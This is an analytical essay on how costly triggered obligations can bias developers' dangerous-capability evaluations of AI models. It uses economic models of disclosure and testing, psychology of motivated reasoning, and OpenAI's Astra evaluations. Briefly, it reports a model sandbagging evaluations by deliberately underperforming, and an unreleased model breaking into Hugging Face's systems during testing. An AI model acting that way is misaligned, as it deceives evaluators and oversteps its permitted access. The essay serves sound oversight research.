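# Evaluator bias when finding a dangerous AI capability triggers costly obligations

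## What dangerous capability evaluations decide and what a positive finding costs

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. AI developers run most of these tests on their own models, and outside groups run some at the developers' invitation. Developers have attached consequences to the results since 2023, and lawmakers have done so more recently. Once a model reaches a stated level of ability, called a capability threshold, the developer may have a "triggered obligation" to add safeguards, hold back a release, pause training or report to a regulator.

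When a positive finding triggers costly obligations, the people who judge the result have a stake in it. A developer has to pay for the response if it finds a dangerous capability, but pays nothing for overlooking one unless harm follows. Evaluators with such a stake may, knowingly or not, miss real dangerous capabilities more often than evaluators without one would. Financial auditors, safety inspectors and clinical researchers face similar conflicts of interest, which scholars have studied for much longer.

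### From a threat to a decision

OpenAI published dated accounts of how it assessed Astra, a model it released in September 2026, so readers can follow one evaluation from start to finish.

An evaluation starts with a description of the threat. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a published company policy that links capabilities to safeguards, has two main capability levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The definition sets no number for "many", so someone has to judge how many systems are enough.

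Staff then choose tasks that represent the threat. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. The evaluators suspected contamination (the model may have seen the material in training), so they built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that ran commands on the host machine as soon as the browser opened a web page file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control of the computer.

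Scores like these depend on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra attempts or further training. A finished product refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it measures its safeguards along with its ability. OpenAI therefore reported Astra's benchmark results under Daybreak Blue, its access program for defensive security work, rather than under the default settings. Outside testers need the same kind of access. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), on a later model, OpenAI supplied a variant with no biological safeguards. SecureBio got access on October 26, gave preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of developer frameworks, lists full elicitation as one of the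 elements these policies share.

Someone must then compare the results with the threshold and decide what follows. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. It is less clear who does the work that supports the group. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision and afterwards inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At both companies, outsiders may contribute tests and comments,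 but people who work for the developer decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

### Positive findings, misses and false alarms

On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in the model Astra. On September 1, it announced that Astra met the threshold. Both are positive findings, meaning conclusions that a model has reached a threshold or that evaluators can no longer rule this out. The first was a failed rule-out, since OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was below the threshold, while the second was a rule-in, based on direct evidence of the capability. A miss occurs when evaluators conclude that a model is below the threshold but it is actually above, and a false alarm is the opposite mistake.

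The effect of an ambiguous result depends on whether the developer has to show that a dangerous capability is present or that it is absent. If safeguards are required only once the capability is shown to be present, an ambiguous result leaves the model unrestricted, but if the developer must rule the capability out before release, the same result triggers the safeguards. Developers have mostly taken the second approach for biological capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that several companies added safeguards to their 2025 models because testing could not exclude meaningful help to novices making biological weapons.

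Ruling out a dangerous capability is much harder than confirming one, because a model's failure at a dangerous task is weaker evidence than its success. A model that builds a working exploit has shown that it can, barring leaked answers or scoring mistakes. A model that fails may lack the ability, or it may have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 2% of attempts, which could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A test of ten attempts will show no successes about 82% of the time. With 200 attempts, that figure falls to about 2%.

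A hypothetical example shows the same asymmetry. Before testing, a model has a 50% chance of being above the threshold for dangerous capability. The test detects 70% of models above the threshold and wrongly flags 2% of those below it. A positive result raises the probability that the model is above the threshold to 97%, but a negative result lowers it only to 23%. If weaker elicitation cuts the detection rate to 40%, a positive result still raises the probability to 95%, but a negative result lowers it only to 38%. An evaluator who does less work therefore gets more negative results, and each is weaker evidence that the model is below the threshold. A careless report can make these results look the same as those from a more thorough test.

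### What a positive finding requires

Developer frameworks mostly call for safeguards, and the laws mostly call for disclosure. The published text of OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and in August 2026 the company announced that it would revise the framework. On September 28, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November 18 the company required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. The 2025 edition of *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes Google DeepMind's rule on who approves the response to an alert.

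| Framework or law | What sets it off | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 version | Thresholds for known and novel chemical or biological weapons, AI sabotage and automated research | Maintain or extend current protections; publish risk analyses, within 30 days for some internal models; delay only models past the automated-research threshold, and only in two competitive situations |
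| OpenAI, April 2025 text with autumn 2026 additions | A High or Critical rating | High: adequate safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well. Reviews before staff use and before release |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 text | An "alert threshold" for a critical capability | A response plan that company councils approve; a safety review before outside release once a model reaches the critical level |
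| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No capability threshold of its own | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk assessment summaries with new models; send the state regular summaries on internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | No capability threshold of its own | Publish and follow a framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | A risk that fails the company's own acceptance criteria | Add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back; send a model report to the EU's AI Office |

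SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, which gives their voluntary promises some legal force. But each company still sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has reached it.

The obligations also vary widely in size. Since its 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's policy has separated what the company will do regardless of what competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could substitute for scarce experts in designing novel biological weapons, the company plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to a wider range of uses, and to give governments policy advice. The industry-wide recommendation is far more demanding and would probably require security against most operations by leading state hackers. An Anthropic evaluator who reports that a model has crossed this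 threshold therefore triggers a smaller binding response than a reader would expect from the description of the danger.

Some of the checks on Anthropic's judgment depend on that same judgment. Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report when the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic itself decides whether the model is past the threshold. A negative finding can therefore remove the requirement for a review by the outsiders best placed to dispute it, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust can still request one.

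### Money, delay, reporting and reputation

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the clearest figure for the cost in money. The company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing being monitored, not to all of OpenAI's computing. The Astra finding caused only part of this increase, because OpenAI already required the monitoring for training and tests with tools on any model at Sol's level or above. The August 7 finding extended it to every use of Astra with tools.

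Safeguards also make the product worse for some customers. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to security. It also opened the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would keep some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. After a false alarm, customers face these restrictions with no safety benefit. This is a good reason not to set thresholds too low, and it also gives an evaluator a legitimate reason to hesitate.

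Delay is harder to measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on September 3, 27 days after the first positive finding, so the finding could have delayed the release by at most 27 days. In the same period, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks because an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. OpenAI gives both the break-in and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, and its accounts do not separate how much delay each caused.

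The first finding at a new capability level probably burdens a developer more than later ones. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity when it released them on November 17, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports, but by then it had already built safeguards for that level. The most drastic decision of the autumn came from alignment tests, which measure what a model tends to do, whereas capability tests measure what it can do. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment results, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

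Reporting takes little staff time, but it gives regulators, outside reviewers and the press a dated statement that they can hold against the company later. OpenAI's August announcement, for example, committed the company to having government agencies and safety organizations test Astra.

A positive finding can harm or help a company's reputation. A company that calls its own product dangerous invites regulation and alarms some customers. But OpenAI's release notice described GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed, and in the next sentence as its first at the Critical level. Security firms want to buy the skill that the threshold measures, so a high rating in cybersecurity also serves as advertising. This seems unlikely to happen with biological weapons. The pressure to miss a capability may therefore vary between domains, even within one company.

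### Four causes of a missed capability

An evaluation can fail to report a dangerous capability because of honest error, unconscious bias, concealment by people, or deliberate underperformance by the model. Evaluator bias covers unconscious bias and concealment by people.

Evaluators make an honest error when they choose unsuitable tasks or run out of time, and would have done so even with nothing at stake. The Hugging Face break-in may be an example. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is plausible, but the low estimate also saved computing power, and an outsider cannot tell from the explanation alone whether that saving influenced the estimate.

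An evaluator's stake in the result can unconsciously bias small choices, such as when to stop trying new prompts or which odd results to recheck, and the evaluator then sincerely believes the verdict. In deliberate concealment, somebody knows or strongly suspects that the model has crossed the danger threshold and leaves this out of the report. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it does not cover most unconscious bias.

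The model itself can also cause an evaluation to miss a dangerous capability by sandbagging, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as "intentionally underperforming". Bengio and colleagues find that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes sandbagging a more practical concern. Sandbagging can happen without evaluator bias, but an evaluator who welcomes a low score has less reason to look for it.

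It is difficult for outsiders to tell bias from honest error, because honest errors also lean toward missing capabilities. Weak elicitation can only make a model look less capable than it is, so even testers with no stake will regularly miss capabilities. A developer's record of misses therefore does not prove bias by itself. Stronger evidence would be that evaluators with a stake miss more than those without one when given the same model and resources, or that misses become more common as positive findings become more costly.

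## How costs change what evaluators report and whether they look

Evaluators are likely to miss dangerous capabilities more often as the obligations triggered by a positive finding become more costly, even if they estimate the danger honestly. Someone has to decide how much evidence is enough, and that decision depends on how much a miss or a false alarm would harm the person making it. The obligations also affect whether a developer runs a test at all and when it stops testing. Economists have studied these choices mostly in sellers, juries and drug companies, but much of the reasoning applies to AI developers.

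### When it pays to declare a danger

Suppose an evaluator has finished testing an AI model and puts the probability that it is dangerous at p. Declaring the danger means reporting a positive finding and meeting the obligation that follows, which costs K whether or not the danger is real. If the danger is real, declaring it prevents harm worth B. Declaring therefore prevents harm worth p × B on average, and it pays when

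p × B > K, or equivalently p > K/B.

Declaring is worth its cost when the probability of danger exceeds the cutoff K/B. The following numbers are illustrative. If K is 1 and B is 20 for society as a whole, declaring is worthwhile for society whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/20, or 5%. A developer that would bear only a quarter of the harm counts B as 5, so it declares above 1/5, or 20%. If the obligation then becomes three times as costly to the developer, K rises to 3 and the cutoff to 3/5, or 60%. A developer that believes its model is 50% likely to be dangerous would now not declare.

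To see how many misses this causes, suppose 20% of AI models are dangerous and each model gets a single test score. Scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for safe models and on 2 for dangerous ones. A score of x is then exp(2x − 2) times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The odds of danger before the test are 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, so after the test they are 0.25 × exp(2x − 2). An evaluator with cutoff c declares when these odds exceed c/(1 − c), which means when

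x > 1 + ½ ln[4c/(1 − c)].

The three cutoffs correspond to scores of about 0.22, 1.00 and 1.90.

| Who decides | K | B | Cutoff | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Cost to society per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 20 | 5% | 4% | 41% | 670 |
| Developer bearing a quarter of the harm | 1 | 5 | 20% | 16% | 16% | 930 |
| The same developer, obligation three times as costly | 3 | 5 | 60% | 46% | 3% | 1,970 |

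The last column shows society's loss, counting 20 for each miss and 1 for each declaration. Declaring every model dangerous without testing would produce a loss of 1,000. The developer's testing at the 60% cutoff is therefore worse for society than this blanket rule, although the developer flags very few safe models and may look careful for that reason.

Two assumptions in the example push its result upward. The first is that only the developer bears the extra cost of the obligation, as when customers move to a rival during a delay. If society bears that cost too, its cutoff rises to 15%, and some of the added reluctance is justified. The second is that the heavier obligation prevents no more harm than the lighter one. If it prevented three times as much, K and B would rise together and the developer's cutoff would stay at 20%.

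The quality of the test matters at least as much as the incentives. If the two groups' scores were one standard deviation apart, moving the cutoff from 5% to 60% would raise misses from 2% to 90%. If they were four standard deviations apart, the same move would raise misses only from about 1% to 6%. Incentives do the most harm when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is when a developer tries to rule out a capability.

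This analysis assumes that costs change only the evaluator's cutoff and do not bias the estimate of p. If costs also distort the estimate, as psychological research on motivated judgment suggests they can, misses would rise further.

### Why a developer may choose not to test

A developer first has to decide whether a test is worth running. In the example with K at 1 and B at 5, a developer that skips the test loses 1 per model on average, because it either pays for the safeguards or accepts a 20% chance of losing 5. Testing cuts the average loss to 0.45, so the test is worth up to 0.55. If the obligation costs 3 instead, a developer that skips the test says nothing and still loses 1 on average, while one that tests loses 0.85, so the test is worth only 0.15. A developer would therefore run a test that costs 0.3 under the lighter obligation but not under the heavier one. Society would still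 want the test under the heavier obligation, since it would be worth 0.33 if someone acted on the results at the 5% cutoff.

The developer in this calculation can still ignore an unwelcome result, so knowing more never hurts it. A duty to disclose what it learns removes that freedom. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, showed that such a duty can discourage testing. They studied sellers who can test the quality of their own products, and found that a seller will choose neither to test nor to disclose only if disclosure is mandatory.

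The paradox arises from how buyers interpret a seller's silence. If testing is cheap and disclosure is voluntary, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result. Sellers with the best results disclose them to avoid that suspicion, which makes the remaining silent sellers look worse, so those with the next best results disclose too, and so on. Economists call this process unraveling. If sellers must disclose any results they have, buyers can assume that a law-abiding seller who says nothing hasn't tested, so sellers can avoid testing without being suspected of hiding a bad result.

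Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, extended the argument to firms that must pay different amounts to learn how risky their products are. In a simplified case, a product is worth 10 to each buyer and is equally likely to cause harm of 0 or 8. Buyers bear the harm, so they pay 10 for a product they know to be safe, 2 for one they know to be harmful, and 6 for one that nobody has tested.

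A firm that tests and must disclose the result will sell at 10 half the time and at 2 the other half, for an average of 6. It could get 6 without testing, so it will not pay anything for the test.

Now suppose disclosure is voluntary and two of every four firms can afford to test. On average, one of those two finds its product safe and announces it. The other finds its product harmful and stays silent, as do the two untested firms. Buyers cannot tell the three silent firms apart, so they expect an average harm of (8 + 4 + 4)/3, or 5.33, and pay 4.67. A firm that tests can expect to receive 10 half the time and 4.67 the other half, an average of 7.33, while a firm that does not test receives 4.67. A firm will therefore pay up to 2.67 for the test.

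In Polinsky and Shavell's full analysis, a test is still worth something to a firm that must disclose the result, because the firm can adjust its price once it knows the risk. With straight-line demand, that value is exactly half of what the information is worth to society. Firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, but they hide the bad news, and either system can leave society better off. Polinsky and Shavell did not conclude that governments should drop disclosure duties.

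Models with other assumptions reach different conclusions. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) found that voluntary disclosure makes people spend too much on acquiring information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2020) found that mandatory disclosure gives the best outcome if seller and buyer start out equally informed, but not if the seller already knows more before investigating. AI developers usually do know more, because they have watched the model during training and often used it internally before the formal evaluation starts. They therefore have some idea of which tests are likely to bring bad news.

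Polinsky and Shavell point out that a disclosure duty would do no harm if a government could control testing perfectly, but regulators control testing only in part. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. A law that requires AI developers to run an evaluation leaves a similar gap if each developer decides how much effort to put into elicitation.

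### The duty to report chemical risks

Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a chemical company to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a substance presents a substantial risk. It does not require the company to look for such information.

Some evidence fits the prediction that companies would avoid testing. In 1998 the EPA reviewed the chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest volumes. It found no basic toxicity data in public sources for 43% of them, and only 7% had a full set of basic tests. But much of the gap would probably have existed without any reporting duty, because toxicity tests cost money and the 1976 act did not require companies to test a chemical before selling it. Some companies may also have held unpublished data.

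Other evidence suggests that the duty led companies to hide results more than to avoid getting them. In 1991 the EPA offered to cap penalties for companies that searched their files for information they should already have reported, and they turned over more than 10,000 reports. These companies had studied their chemicals, or obtained other people's studies, and had not reported the results. From 1998, companies also volunteered to supply basic data on more than 2,000 high-volume chemicals, although the EPA had warned that it might otherwise require testing.

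None of this evidence isolates the effect of section 8(e). Doing so would require comparing similar chemicals with and without the duty to report, or comparing testing rates before and after it. The chemical record does show that such a duty can fail because firms don't comply. Polinsky and Shavell largely set this problem aside by assuming that the state can find out, at least some of the time, whether a firm has the information.

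For AI, the incentive to avoid testing depends on who carries the burden of proof. If safeguards are required only after danger is proven, a developer can avoid them by not testing. If the developer must rule out the danger to avoid safeguards, it has a strong incentive to test, but also an incentive to use a weak test.

### How heavier penalties can reduce convictions

K can affect a decision even when the party making it does not bear K. Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, made this argument about criminal trials. Earlier economists had assumed that policymakers could set the size of a penalty and the probability of conviction separately. Andreoni argued that when a court convicts only beyond reasonable doubt, the probability of conviction falls as the penalty rises. Imposing the maximum penalty for every offense could therefore encourage crime.

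A juror who thinks that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one should convict only if the probability of guilt exceeds 9/10. If a harsher sentence makes a wrongful conviction three times as bad as before, and nothing else changes, the cutoff rises to 27/28, or about 96%, and the juror should now acquit a defendant whose guilt seems 93% certain.

Bindler and Hjalmarsson (2018), in *How Punishment Severity Affects Jury Verdicts*, tested the idea on records from London's Old Bailey criminal court from 1772 to 1871. England abolished the death penalty for different offenses at different times, so they could compare changes in convictions for the affected offenses with changes for the others. They also studied the effect of the American Revolution, which suddenly stopped Britain from shipping convicts to its American colonies. Juries convicted more often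 after both changes, and the increase lasted.

The American Economic Association's *Fitting the punishment to the crime* (2018) reports that the chance of conviction rose by 22 percentage points after the death penalty was abolished and by about 5 points after convict transportation stopped. The death penalty result is more reliable. The transportation result comes from comparing the years before and after the change, so other wartime changes could have contributed. The records also cannot show how many of the additional convictions were correct.

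Jurors had no money at stake, so these results reflect reluctance to impose a harsh penalty rather than self-interest. An AI evaluator with no financial tie to the developer might feel a similar reluctance if a positive finding would stop a major release on thin evidence. Making evaluators financially independent would not remove this pressure. In the earlier worked example, the share of dangerous models that received any safeguards fell from 84% to 54% when the obligation became three times as costly. If the cutoffs then stayed fixed, the heavier safeguards would have to prevent about 1.55 times as much harm per flagged model to match the lighter ones.

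*How to Be Reasonable* (2016), a post on the blog The Big Questions, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its simple model, jurors should demand strong evidence when the penalty is a year in jail and accept fairly weak evidence when it is 50 years. The post is about which standard would be best for an average citizen, who risks both wrongful conviction and becoming a victim of crime, whereas Andreoni's theory describes how people respond to the penalty in the case before them. Both could be right. A regulator might want evaluators to accept fairly weak evidence of the gravest dangers, while the evaluators demand strong evidence because they are thinking about the costly pause their finding would cause.

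### Who decides when to stop testing

An evaluator can also affect the result by choosing when to stop. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) analyzed this choice with drug approval in mind. In their model, a company pays for research and gains from approval whether or not its product is good. A regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see the evidence as it gradually arrives. The regulator would approve the product once the probability that it is good reaches a cutoff that depends on those gains and losses, much as K/B does.

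If the company decides when to stop testing, it applies for approval as soon as the evidence reaches the regulator's cutoff. It fakes nothing, but it never runs the further tests that might have changed the regulator's mind. Suppose, as before, that 80% of AI models are safe, and that a regulator allows release once it is 95% sure of safety. If testing costs nothing and takes no time, the company keeps testing each model until the evidence either reaches 95% or shows that the model is dangerous. The starting probability then fixes the share of models that reach the cutoff at 0.80/0.95, or 84%. These include all the safe models and about a fifth of the dangerous ones. A regulator that could insist on more testing would also catch the dangerous models that reached the cutoff.

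The comparison changes when research is expensive or delay causes losses. A regulator that does not pay for the research asks for too much of it, and the company responds by abandoning good products sooner. Henry and Ottaviani found that a regulator does better by committing in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard, which keeps the company researching. If research is expensive enough or the losses from delay are large enough, society does best by leaving the company in control. The case for leaving the developer in control is probably much weaker when an error could contribute to a mass-casualty attack, because the harm would far outweigh the cost of more testing.

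The regulator in Henry and Ottaviani's model sees all the evidence, or at least how long the research lasted, so early stopping cannot mislead it about how strong the evidence is. Readers of AI evaluations often lack this information, and if they don't know whether a developer tried a task ten times or two hundred, they cannot correct for early stopping. Stopping early is also a more dependable tactic in AI testing than in a drug trial, because weak elicitation can only lower the result, while more data in a drug trial can move the estimate either way.

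*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies sellers who privately choose their own test and can conceal a bad result by claiming that the test was inconclusive. These sellers tend to choose simple pass/fail tests that are too easy to pass, and a regulator can improve matters by setting a minimum standard. But sellers also prefer accurate tests to noisy ones, and those who already have good news choose harder tests to prove it. A developer confident that its AI model is safe may likewise welcome a demanding evaluation.

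This kind of strategic behavior has some experimental support. In the laboratory study *Persuasion Bias in Science*, participants playing researchers could use private information to select the sample that would win them approval, and they did so largely as theory predicted. The participants who judged their results departed significantly from the theory, so audiences may not correct for the bias exactly as economic models assume.

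### When liability, reputation or concern for safety reverses the prediction

The basic rule treats the developer as a single decision maker who weighs average costs and benefits and faces no consequences beyond K and its share of the harm. A fuller version of the developer's cutoff is

(K − A) / (sB + L).

Here s is the share of the harm that the developer bears, and A is anything it gains from a positive finding, such as publicity. L is the average penalty or loss of reputation it would suffer for missing a real danger, counting undiscovered misses as zero. With K at 3, B at 20, s at a quarter and A at zero, the cutoff is 60% if L is zero, 20% if L is 10, and 5%, the same as society's, if L is 55. Above 55 the prediction reverses, and the developer declares dangers on weaker evidence than society would want. If only one miss in five is discovered, each penalty has to be five times as large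 to have the same effect as if every miss were discovered.

Gains from a positive finding (A) can also reverse the prediction. An A of 2 lowers the cutoff to 20% even with no penalty, and once A exceeds the cost K, the developer profits from declaring every model dangerous. This is more likely for cybersecurity than for biological weapons.

Strict liability can also restore the incentive to test. Under this rule, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Buyers then have no reason to care about the risk, and Polinsky and Shavell show that a duty to disclose no longer discourages testing, because the firm wants to know what damages to expect. Under negligence rules, a firm pays only if it took too little care. Firms therefore take enough care to avoid liability, and the duty to disclose discourages testing as much as it would without liability.

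Large AI harms do not fit the strict-liability case well, since no company can pay damages greater than its assets. For a large enough catastrophe, s stays well below 1 under any liability rule. The separate fines for breaking disclosure rules are currently modest. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is probably small compared with the cost of holding back a flagship model for a month.

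Economists disagree about whether heavier penalties for concealment reveal more information. In Dye (2017), *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, sellers disclose less often as damages for withholding rise or detection becomes more likely, plausibly because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller stays silent. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that the risk of litigation discourages companies from announcing good news but can still improve the overall flow of information. Dye's result may not apply well to AI, because the likely victims are often not the customers and so would not pay a silent developer more in the hope of damages.

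Penalties that depend on what a company knew can discourage testing. If a developer runs a thorough evaluation, records an alarming result, and then releases the model, the record is evidence against it. A developer that never ran the evaluation may be able to plead ignorance, unless the law also penalizes failing to test.

Reputation works only if outsiders treat missing results with suspicion. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists the conditions for unraveling, including that buyers know the range of quality on offer and draw the right conclusion from silence. It notes that restaurants have usually not posted their hygiene reports until regulators made them. In a laboratory experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin, described in Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is*, people with private information disclosed good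 news and withheld bad news, and the other participants judged their silence too favorably. If readers of AI safety reports are as trusting, a developer will lose little by leaving out a test.

Concern for safety raises s. Someone who cares about all of the harm, whoever suffers it, has an s of 1, which with K at 3 gives a cutoff of 15% instead of 60%. Such a person also has more reason to run a test, because it might prevent harm. But concern for safety and exposure to the cost both vary within a company. A researcher who worries about biological attacks and has no sales target may want to declare a danger at 10%, while an executive responsible for the release date may want to wait for 60%. The company's effective cutoff depends on which of them makes the final decision and how much of the evidence reaches that person.

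## How evaluators reach convenient conclusions without intending to

An evaluator who dreads the obligations that a positive finding would trigger may demand stronger evidence. The dread can also make the AI model look less dangerous to them. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people lean toward the conclusions they want, usually while believing they are following the evidence.

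This distortion adds to the effect of a higher cutoff. In the bell-curve example, a developer that declares a model dangerous when the probability of danger exceeds 20% misses 16% of dangerous models. Suppose, for illustration, that its evaluators sincerely put the odds of danger at a third of what the evidence supports. A model that is 43% likely to be dangerous then looks 20% likely to them, and the developer misses 33% of dangerous models. With a 60% cutoff, the same distortion raises the share missed from 46% to 67%.

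### "Can I believe this?" and "Must I believe this?"

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, say that people ask whether they can believe a welcome claim but whether they must believe an unwelcome one. Almost any claim has some support, so people soon find enough to accept a claim they like. Almost any evidence also has some flaw, so a careful search usually turns up a reason to reject a claim they dislike. Kunda (1990) argued that people still need a justification that looks reasonable, which limits how much their wishes can sway their conclusions. Wishes have more influence when the evidence is ambiguous.

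Dawson and her coauthors tested the idea with a logic puzzle. In the original version, a rule says that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Only turning over E or 7 can prove the rule wrong. Many people choose 4, which can only support the rule, and overlook 7. About 20% of people typically solve the puzzle.

First, 44 Cornell students filled in a questionnaire that classed them as high or low in "emotional lability", or how strong and changeable their emotions were. They then had to check a claim that everyone of one type in a certain study had died early. The four cards represented people in that study. Of the 24 students whose claim was about their own type, 11 (46%) chose the two cards that could disprove it. Of the other 20, only two (10%) did.

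The threatened students reasoned better than the others, so motivated reasoning can come from uneven effort even when each step is sound. OpenAI was sensible to build a fresh test after Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Evaluators would introduce bias if they checked surprisingly high scores this way but accepted surprisingly low ones without looking for a broken tool or a poor prompt.

What people want to be true also affects when they stop looking for evidence. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* recounts an experiment in which Ditto and Lopez (1992) told people that they were testing themselves for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put saliva on a paper strip. Some believed that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, others that it would turn green if they were healthy. It was ordinary paper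 and never changed color. People for whom no change meant bad news waited much longer before accepting the result and were more likely to repeat the test. In another experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence from unflattering information on cards, which they turned over one at a time. Those who liked the student turned over more cards before deciding than those who did not.

Evaluators who double-check only the results that surprise them can badly distort their conclusions, even when each test is fair. Suppose the earlier hypothetical test, with its 70% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate, errs independently each time it is run. An evaluator who repeats every positive result, and reports it only if the second test agrees, detects just 49% of the models above the threshold. An evaluator who instead repeats every negative result, and reports a positive if the second test finds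 one, detects 91% of them and wrongly flags about 4% of those below it.

The same unevenness can affect elicitation. Good elicitation requires evaluators to keep revising their procedures when a model fails, although Greenwald, Pratkanis and colleagues (1986) criticized researchers who keep revising theirs until they get the result their theory predicts. Evaluators may give up sooner when the failures suit them. They may sincerely believe they have done enough, unlike the company in Henry and Ottaviani's model, which stops testing strategically.

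However, extra scrutiny of bad news is sometimes reasonable. Someone who feels healthy has reason to doubt a test that indicates a dangerous deficiency, regardless of what they hope is true. Evaluators who have watched every earlier model fail at a task similarly have reason to suspect a scoring error the first time one succeeds. The saliva experiment cannot fully separate the effects of such expectations from the effects of wishes. Experiments that randomly assign people to a side are more informative, because the side they are assigned has no bearing on the facts.

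### How taking a side changes the reading of evidence

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed experiments they had run with several coauthors. Participants played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit and tried to negotiate a settlement. Both sides read the same case materials, but plaintiffs expected a larger award than defendants did and thought a larger settlement was fair. This difference made the pairs less likely to settle.

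Participants who learned which side they were on only after reading the materials were less biased and settled more often than those who knew from the start. This suggests that a stake in the outcome affects how people take in evidence, as well as what they say about it afterwards. Babcock and Loewenstein also reported a field study of pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where teachers' unions and school boards chose different neighboring districts as the fair comparison, each to its own advantage.

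The participants in the lawsuit experiments were openly partisan, whereas AI evaluators are supposed to be impartial. But a developer's own evaluators have the less favorable timing, because they usually know before the first test which result would bring restrictions or a delay.

Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, whose job is to be objective, to review the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment instruments. Those who thought they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they worked for the defense, and the gap was wider on the instrument that leaves more to the scorer's judgment.

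The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that the deception was necessary because lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them. In a real trial, that choice alone could explain a difference between the two sides' experts, but the experiment ruled out this explanation. AI developers also choose their outside evaluators, so selection and allegiance could both affect evaluation results.

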